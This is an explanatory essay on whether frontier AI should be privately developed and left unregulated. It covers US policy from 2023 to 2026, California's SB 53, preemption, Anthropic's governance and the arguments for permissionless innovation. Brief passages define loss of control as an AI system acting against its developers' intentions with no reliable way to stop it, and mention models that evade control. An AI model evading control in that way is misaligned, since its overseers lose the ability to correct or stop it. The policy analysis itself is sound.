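# The Case for Private, Unregulated AI Development and the Risks It Is Weighed Against

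## What private and unregulated AI development would mean

Under private, unregulated AI development, private companies would build the most capable AI systems and choose their own safety rules, with no law setting safety standards specifically for AI. Investors, company founders, free-market think tanks and, since January 2025, the White House have defended versions of this approach. Many AI safety researchers and regulators reject it, mainly because the people a dangerous system could harm have no say in how a company builds it. The dispute is sharpest in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of June 2026, according to a review of federal policy by the law firm Lathrop GPM.

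The debate over unregulated AI development is about safety standards and who, if anyone, should be able to impose them. Safety standards are stated requirements for testing, securing, disclosing or limiting a model to prevent serious harm. The word "unregulated" is used loosely here, since hardly anyone proposes to exempt AI companies from the laws on fraud, contracts or hacking.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

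A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, program a computer and analyse images, whereas a narrow model only plays chess or ranks search results. Because the most capable models change every few months, lawmakers look for a fixed test. They usually choose training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law defines a frontier developer as whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model.

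Compute is a crude proxy for capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains had come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and giving them more computing time to answer. Developers can also use distillation, which cheaply trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. A capable model might therefore fall under the compute threshold. In June 2026, the federal government chose instead to identify frontier models by their cyberattack and defence capabilities.

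Private ownership of AI development is already the norm, so arguing for it means defending the status quo. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a small number of organisations build the most advanced ones. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Stanford HAI also found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding the size of the model and of its training data.

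### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

In the first stage, training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, images or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it, for example by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule at this stage applies to the developer before anyone has used the model. It might require the developer to give notice of a large training run or to protect against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

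A company can then use the finished model for its own coding and research before any customer sees it, or without ever selling it. Outsiders know especially little about this internal use, and a law that covers only products on sale does not cover it. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must also cover unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models.

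A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, so it can monitor for abuse, fix faults and cut off users. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone download and run the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model like this, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Rules that take effect only after release therefore come too late for much of what a regulator might want to do about open-weight models.

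Customers come last, and they either build products on the model or just use it. The law can apply to users as well as developers. According to Schmidt in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, Texas forbids creating or using AI for listed purposes such as child exploitation and unlawful discrimination, and liability depends on intent.

Which stage matters most depends on the harm one fears:

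- Misuse is harm done by people who use a model on purpose, for example in cyberattacks.
- An accident is harm that nobody intended, from a system that fails to work as its developer or user meant it to.
- Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.
- Concentration of power is a situation in which AI gives a small group, in a company or a government, economic, political or military power that others can no longer check.

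Rules on releasing models are most effective against misuse, because a criminal needs access to the model or a stolen copy. They do little about a model that escapes its developers' control while only their own staff are using it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the text of the law, which is based on the idea of "catastrophic risk", defined as "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers weapons assistance, cyberattacks and models that evade control, but not concentration of power, which no test of a model before release would detect.

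### Four proposals that often travel together

Someone who favours "private, unregulated AI" may have any of these in mind:

- Private research: companies, and not public bodies, should own and run frontier research.
- Self-set standards: companies should write their own safety standards and check their own compliance.
- No AI safety statute: legislatures should pass no safety law specific to AI.
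- Preemption: federal law should override state AI laws.

The term "privatisation" adds to the confusion because people use it both for transferring research from public to private hands and for transferring the job of setting and checking standards. A government could do either without the other.

Developers can support private AI research and still favor regulation. Anthropic, the private frontier developer led by Dario Amodei, supported SB 53, a binding AI safety law, while two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Private firms also make aircraft and medicines under some of the strictest safety rules in existence.

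A statute can also rely on standards that developers set themselves. SB 53 requires the largest developers to have and publish a safety framework, but leaves much of its content to them.

Preemption is the proposal easiest to confuse with having no law. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws but also legally require AI firms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. That draft could win votes from advocates of strict national control, and opponents of all AI regulation would have good reason to vote against it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a milder draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's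 complaint that this draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Even President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws has a "minimally burdensome national standard" as its declared aim. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists protecting children, respecting copyright, preventing censorship and safeguarding communities as goals for the national framework, but not testing for dangerous capabilities. If Congress wrote a standard limited to those goals, preempting state laws would have nearly the same effect on frontier models as having no AI safety statute. The two proposals are logically distinct, but how much they differ in practice depends on what the federal law contains.

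### From general law to licences

Possible rules for AI range from no AI-specific law to full state control. The table orders them by how much they burden developers, not by how much they improve safety.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing general law | Obey the laws on fraud, hacking, contracts and injury that bind everyone | Prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers |
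| Voluntary commitments | Keep a public promise about safety that no law compels | The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 |
| Disclosure duties | Publish safety plans and reports on models | SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities about serious failures | SB 53's reports of stolen weights or of harm from system failures |
| Mandatory audits | Let an independent body check compliance | Yearly audits of listed companies' accounts |
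| Pre-release approval | Wait for an official yes before release | Approval of new medicines |
| Licensing | Hold a permit, which the state can withdraw, to do the work at all | Nuclear power stations |

In practice the categories overlap. The accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is still voluntary because no law requires a company to hire one. The power to block a model, as in the Senate draft, is lighter than pre-release approval because a developer can go ahead unless the government objects, rather than having to wait for permission. Rules can also move from one category to another over time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the state can enforce.

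Pre-release approval and licensing are precautionary rules, which require evidence of safety before a company may develop or release a technology. The opposite approach is permissionless innovation, which lets anyone build and sell products without prior approval, with the law acting once someone has shown harm. People who want AI "unregulated" generally mean only the first two rows of the table. Their opponents' positions range across the remaining rows, and someone who supports incident reporting may well think licensing is a mistake.

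### US policy, 2023 to 2026

Federal policy has moved along this range in both directions, though it has never gone as far as approval or licensing.

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government.
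- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. Three days later, as Lathrop GPM recounts, he signed another to promote American leadership in AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, weeks before California's took effect. The order does not itself void any state law, as Schmidt points out. It sets federal lawyers to challenge them in court.
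- 2 June 2026: Trump signed an order on frontier models that invites developers to give the government early access. Its text, in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported. It is a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

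The 2023 order is the only measure here that placed a binding safety duty on frontier developers, and it lasted less than fifteen months. The text of the 2026 accord does allow that turning its steps into law may make sense over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### The main camps

Founders and venture capitalists are the most enthusiastic supporters of leaving AI unregulated. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026, they welcomed the government's hands-off approach and expected it to raise profits at companies that build AI for defence and security, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), an Associated Press report. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose head advises Trump on science and technology, organised many of the week's events.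 The administration shares the investors' dislike of mandatory rules. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters on the day of the accord that the companies would be "policing each other". But his administration also wants an early look at the strongest models for national security, which is more than a pure free-market position would give it.

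Several trade associations largely agree with the investors, but not entirely. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology lobby, opposed SB 53 but would have dropped their opposition in return for amendments.

The frontier developers disagree with one another, and sometimes a single company takes positions that are in tension. Amodei signed the accord, but said at the same White House meeting that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

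The other side includes safety researchers and advocacy groups who want binding rules. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". This side also includes Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups that sponsored SB 53, and the state legislators who passed it. Members of Congress such as Obernolte and Trahan fit neither side well, since they would give the industry relief from state laws as part of a federal framework. The bargaining is over what that framework should require in return.

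## Whether companies or the state should run frontier research

Any federal framework that Congress passes will apply mostly to research that companies already own. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them on their own, partnerships between companies and universities made five, academia made one, and other bodies made two. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The count doesn't cover every model released, because the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps the underlying list, picks models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations.

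Industry's exact share of training compute is harder to state because the leading American developers no longer report how much they use. The highest figures Epoch AI could estimate belonged to industry. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reported that companies were already responsible for almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs.

Universities still write most AI papers, with 68% of publications in 2024 coming from academia, 12% from government institutions and 11% from industry, according to Stanford HAI. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing. One likely reason for the drop is that companies now publish less of what they learn. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

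### How research moved into companies

AI research began moving from universities to industry well before ChatGPT. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) compared the graduates and computing power each sector drew on with the papers and models it produced. About 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out" of deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent progress, in which large networks learn patterns from data.

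Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used publication records to track researchers who moved from universities to companies, then estimated which researchers were most likely to move. They found a growing net flow to industry, especially from elite universities to firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave. After the move, researchers' citations at first rose relative to those of similar researchers who stayed, but the gain faded with time.

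The move matters for what people study as well as who employs them. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) used the text of preprints to measure the range of topics in AI research. Work involving companies covered a narrower range than academic work and had more influence. It leaned towards methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and away from health applications and the social effects of AI. Companies may be better at choosing methods that work, and the success of large models since 2020 supports that reading, but it doesn't explain why health should get less attention.

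### What public programmes supply

Public programmes in the United States and Europe mainly supply computing time to researchers and do not build frontier models. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers, data and models. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donate much of what it offers, so the public alternative to private AI depends partly on private donations. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data to train models for research. A month earlier, the department had announced that it would work with Nvidia and Oracle to build a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

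By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. JUPITER, the fastest public machine in Europe when it opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 17.1 million chips of roughly that generation. JUPITER has about one seven-hundredth of that capacity, and climate scientists and physicists use it too. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Sites of that size could train large models, though private developers already use clusters as large.

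Public institutions can build a complete model, though on a smaller scale than the leading companies. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, together with its training data and code. Few companies disclose that much. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, so researchers cannot use it to find out how a frontier model behaves.

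### The case for private ownership

The argument for leaving frontier research with companies starts with the money and staff they already have. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time, or around $300 billion in today's money. A government that took over several such companies would have to compensate their owners, keep their staff and raise comparable sums from taxes every year.

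This is a strong argument against a quick takeover, but it has little bearing on who should be in charge. Governments have paid for very large technical projects when they thought them important enough. They can also contract the work out to companies, which leaves the staff where they are.

A second premise is that rival firms correct each other's errors. If one developer ships a bad product, customers can move to another. If one developer has a mistaken theory of how to make a model safe, its rivals may be trying something else, whereas a single national laboratory could impose its mistake on everyone. But customers can only punish faults they notice while there is still time to switch, and they cannot notice faults in a model that a company uses internally. Switching also helps little if all the firms have the same weakness, which is more likely when they share methods, as *A narrowing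 of AI research?* suggests they do. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect useful products, but a weaker reason to expect protection from rare, severe failures that hurt people who never bought anything.

The third premise is that a state that owned the most capable AI would hold dangerous power. Adam Thierer defends private development in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the free-market R Street Institute. He notes that each major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even state ownership, in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. The worry about state power has more force for AI than it had for the telephone. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and police to carry out their orders, and can be stopped if enough of those people refuse. A government that could hand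 much of this work to AI would need fewer people to cooperate.

Private ownership leaves someone outside the government who can refuse its demands. Anthropic, for example, could fight the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, which a government laboratory could not have done. But a state can pressure private companies through contracts, security law and export controls, and a company that depends on official goodwill may not refuse often. Any argument for private ownership also needs to compare the power of executives with that of the state. Company executives have no police force, but voters did not elect them and cannot remove them.

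None of the three premises rules out safety law, any more than private ownership does for aircraft or medicines.

### The case for public or joint projects

Supporters of public research usually begin with access to compute. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), taking part in elite conferences now correlates strongly with having specialised hardware. Institutions without it cannot work at the frontier. The same paper cites Masakhane, a volunteer network that builds language tools for African languages, as proof that collaboration can sometimes make up for scale, but treats it as an exception. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* adds that if only a few firms can build the best models, customers may pay more and the firms may have less reason to compete on research. These are good arguments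 for public computing centres, but they don't require the state to own OpenAI.

Markets do not fund some kinds of research. A company has little reason to pay for a tool in a language with few paying customers, or for a safety method that its competitors can copy for free. Grants can pay for both. Studies that need a frontier model's weights or training records are more difficult, because the government needs either a frontier model of its own or a legal right of access to someone else's.

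Security is a better argument for a single project. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run, and private companies would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined this argument in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note for Forethought, a small research institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Hadshar and Davidson point out that one project would offer attackers fewer ways in than several. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a government can help private laboratories with security without owning them. State secrecy has also failed before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb, passed designs from it to the Soviet Union.

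Advocates of public ownership also expect more democratic control. Legislators can question an agency's head, cut its budget and change its mandate, while an ordinary citizen has no such power over a company. The more secret a project is, the less useful these powers are. Congress funded the Manhattan Project even though only a few of its members knew what it was for, and a national AI project would probably be secret too, since better security is one of the main reasons for having one.

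Finally, a single project would stop American firms from racing each other to release the next model. Its effect on the race with China is much less clear. Hadshar and Davidson say it could widen or shrink the American lead. Pooling resources could speed up American work, and the larger lead would leave more time for caution. But the project could also frighten China into speeding up, and bureaucracy and the loss of domestic competition might slow American work.

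### A national project and an international laboratory

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official proposal for a national project, a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The government would sign long-term contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and fund them, so the firms would stay private. The commission wanted the United States to race to AGI, so its proposal offers little to people who favour a national project as a way to slow AI development.

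Others want the state to own the companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left to "oligarchs" while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. If the comparison is right, private ownership is hard to defend, since no government lets a company keep nuclear weapons. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI has civilian customers, so a state that nationalised it would also supply software to hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties.

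Support for state ownership does not follow the usual party lines. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. A minority stake brings in money and perhaps some influence, but the company's managers still run the research.

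The international proposal comes from Forethought. *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the arguments for such a project and ends with a draft treaty in plain English, giving more detail than most proposals on this scale. The paper is unfinished, and its author does not plan to continue it. In a podcast on the proposals, Forethought's researchers also suggested a historical model in Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964. Most proposals for joint AI development treat AI as a weapon or as a scientific project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, whereas Intelsat ran a commercial service. Countries invested in it and used it, and larger investors had more votes, so the United States dominated at first but other members had a real share.

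For AI, that would mean a coalition led by the United States in which allies contribute money, chips or talent in return for access and votes. The allies would gain some say over a technology that American companies now control. The United States seems to have less reason to agree, since its companies are already ahead. A permanent voting majority would make it more likely to join, but would also make the laboratory nearly a national project with foreign funding. China would be outside the coalition, so the race between the two would continue.

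### Whether either arrangement disperses power

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether one Western project would be better than several, but they tentatively conclude that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. Forethought labels their piece a rough research note. Their reasoning depends on the several private projects actually limiting one another.

Those limits are modest at present. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. These companies and their rivals also share suppliers. Stanford HAI found that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of AI computing capacity and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip. Some competitors also own shares in one another. Google holds shares in Anthropic, though they are of a special class that carries almost no votes. The industry is still less concentrated than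 it would be with a single laboratory, but customers, researchers and governments have far fewer than dozens of developers to choose from.

A state project has the opposite weakness. Elections, courts and a legislature can restrain the people who run it, but those people answer to an executive that already commands the army and the police. If the project weakened the other restraints, no independent laboratory would be left with comparable models. An international laboratory would do better on this point, provided that several governments could each block a decision and none could take the model weights for itself. These vetoes would also slow the laboratory's work, which its supporters might not consider a fault.

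The comparison changes if one developer gets far ahead of the rest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI greatly accelerated its own development, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, whether it was run by a company, a country or a coalition. Having several firms disperses power as long as laggards keep catching up within months, as they have so far. If they stop, who controls the winner matters far more than how many firms there were at the start. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

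### Who controls a private laboratory: Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows unusually clearly how a frontier developer is controlled. A company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, and the filing describes how votes would be divided after the sale. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty allows directors to give up profit for safety but does not determine how often they will.

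The filing creates five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
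| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Only classes A and N carry a financial interest in the company. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own around a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that. They would still keep their voting majority, because it comes from the single Class F share and new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree, that share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

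Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to act as a check on the company's founders and investors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. When Anthropic set up the trust, it could elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust now has the right to elect a majority, and that right does not expire.

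Anthropic's trustees can elect directors, but they cannot directly stop a release. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they thought a model too dangerous, they could advise the board against releasing it or replace the directors they had chosen, and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might work in a slow disagreement about the company's direction, but it would be much less useful in the week before a launch, particularly if the trustees knew only what management had told them.

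The trust has also been slow to use its power. On 7 October 2026 it could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since May. That left the trust's three directors and three others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided an even split.

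The trust may also not survive a serious conflict. In June, before the filing became public, Fortune (2026) described a paper which found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Mowshowitz, reading the new filing, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees might well side with the trustees over safety, since many joined Anthropic because of it, but their votes would also affect the value of their own shares.

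The choice of trustees also matters. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are experienced and independent, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

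The founders' company and the trust could together elect every director, so with seven founders and five trustee seats, at most twelve people would choose the whole board. Public shareholders would have almost no say, which protects the company from investors who want it to cut safety spending. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which also makes a hostile takeover harder. But the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote and must rely on the trustees to consider their interests.

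State officials have more direct influence over OpenAI, where a non-profit foundation controls a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 only under certain conditions, including that a safety committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release. Such conditions can also change. One critic told Fortune that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

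## The argument for waiting until harm is shown

Supporters of permissionless innovation want the law to step in only after someone has shown harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is the idea's best-known advocate. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) described America's approach to technology as "try-first" and Europe's as "regulate-first".

In its strongest form, the argument is that regulators should have to show harm before they restrict a technology, and innovators should not have to show safety in advance. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal defence of the idea, calls this "a jurisprudential allocation of burdens". The rule has an exception. As R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it, Thierer would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". An older article he co-wrote for Communications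 of the ACM, *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, says that "killer robots" and other existential threats might need more serious control. Many people who want rules for frontier models think they are dealing with that kind of threat, so part of the dispute is about whether the exception applies.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the case more combatively in 2023. In a June essay for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he called the development of AI "a moral obligation". In a manifesto that October, he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. He also listed the precautionary principle as an enemy. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) criticized the list of enemies for spoiling what could have been a powerful argument about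 the risks of slowing innovation. The libertarian Cato Institute now makes much the same case more calmly.

Together these writers rely on four premises:

1. Regulators cannot foresee how the technology will develop, so early rules will be bad rules.
2. Delay costs large benefits, which nobody sees because they never arrive.
3. Most harms can be corrected after they appear.
4. Existing law already covers them.

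Premises 1 and 2 concern the drawbacks of acting early. They aren't enough to justify waiting without premises 3 and 4, which are supposed to show that waiting has few drawbacks.

### Premise 1: regulators cannot foresee the technology

According to the Cato Institute essay, designing a full regulatory framework while AI is changing so fast is perhaps "the height of policymaker hubris." History offers some support for this view. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

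Their second example, which is closer to the subject, is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The bill's cost test would have been out of date within its first year.

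One objection to waiting is that a regulator who cannot predict what the next model will do also cannot predict that its harms will be mild. Institutions also sometimes react too late. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed Covid-19 as less prevalent than flu, and that the International Energy Agency kept forecasting that solar power would stop growing while it grew by roughly 25% a year. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are unknown. By the time people know the effects, they depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

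Supporters of waiting can answer that a late law at least draws on evidence, while a bad early law tends to stay in force. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical limits into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to report their own test results, because legislators can write that requirement without forecasting anything.

### Premise 2: the lost benefits are large and unseen

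Thierer and his co-author illustrate this premise with misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers. They write that the Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of it in the 1980s caused up to 15,000 deaths. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a dangerous drug they approve can be identified and can sue, while people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them.

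Their other example is driverless cars. Human drivers killed about 40,000 people on American roads in 2016, and the article cites an estimate that autonomous vehicles could cut deaths by up to 90%. In a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, a 5% regulatory delay led to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay led to 112,400. For AI in general, the Cato Institute essay reports forecasts that it will raise American output over a decade by anywhere from 1% or 2% to 15%.

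These figures depend on the technology working as well as its supporters hope. Regulation can also protect people who never learn that they would have been harmed, as it did when the same agency kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s.

The premise is sound, but the size of the loss depends on how long the delay is and how many products it affects. If a developer holds back a new model for a month, users go a month without its improvements over the previous one. A permanent licensing system would cause a much larger loss, because it would slow every model and discourage some companies from starting at all. Nuclear power is a warning about lasting restrictions of this kind. Winter and Bullock, who favour some government action on AI, think that barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths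 from air pollution.

### Premise 3: most harms can be corrected afterwards

Ordinary faults can plainly be dealt with after they appear. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, and customers can sue over it. Thierer and his co-author expect courts, insurance markets, competitors and changing social habits to handle most of these problems. The Cato Institute essay also argues from history that people have predicted doom for nearly every promising technology, and that in every case the benefits far outweighed the harm.

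That history includes aircraft and medicines, though, which governments regulated strictly, so it cannot show how those technologies would have turned out if governments had waited. The harms that worry people about frontier models are also exceptions to "most harms", because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released or revive people who have died in an attack. Winter and Bullock illustrate the point with nuclear technology, where someone may think that governments overregulated power stations and still not want private individuals to buy bombs.

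Andreessen has a better reply than the historical one. He accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but says it will also help the people whose job is to stop them, for example in cyberdefence and biological defence. Defenders would then correct harms as fast as they arose. This is most plausible where defenders can act quickly, as when a company patches its own software, and less so for a hospital with old equipment or a new disease that takes months to vaccinate against. Defenders also gain most if they get a capable model before attackers do, which requires someone to delay its general release.

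### Premise 4: existing law already covers the harms

Andreessen wrote in the a16z essay that "we don't even need new laws." Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was legal. He added that if someone finds one, the legislature can ban it.

Thierer makes a similar argument about civil law. He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which stated in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. Federal agencies can also use their existing powers. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in health, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can oversee automated trading. This is a strong argument against the claim that no law covers AI that recommends loans or reads X-rays.

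This argument works less well for the companies that train frontier models. The law against hacking punishes the hacker, if the police can find and arrest him. It doesn't specify what a developer must test before releasing a model that is very good at hacking. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They write that a company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably not have broken any law, though it might have caused significant harm. Whether victims could sue the developer afterwards is a separate question of liability law. Punishment also does little to deter a foreign intelligence service or an attacker who expects to die.

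The more careful defenders do not claim that existing law covers everything. The Cato Institute essay says existing law can handle "much of the possible downside". Thierer told Congress that it could consider light federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. He also suggested more authority and money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates frontier models. Although he also wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models, he leaves more room for safety law than the slogan "permissionless" suggests.

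### When a delay is worth its cost

A small calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose that delaying a model costs society 10 units of benefit. If the company releases it now, there is a 1% chance of an irreversible loss of size L. Testing during the delay would catch half of the cases in which the loss would otherwise happen. The expected loss that the delay avoids is then

0.01 × 0.5 × L = 0.005 L,

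and the delay pays only if this is more than 10. The break-even point is L = 2,000. If L is 1,000, the delay avoids an expected loss of 5 and costs 10, so the company should release the model. If L is 5,000, it avoids 25 and the company should wait.

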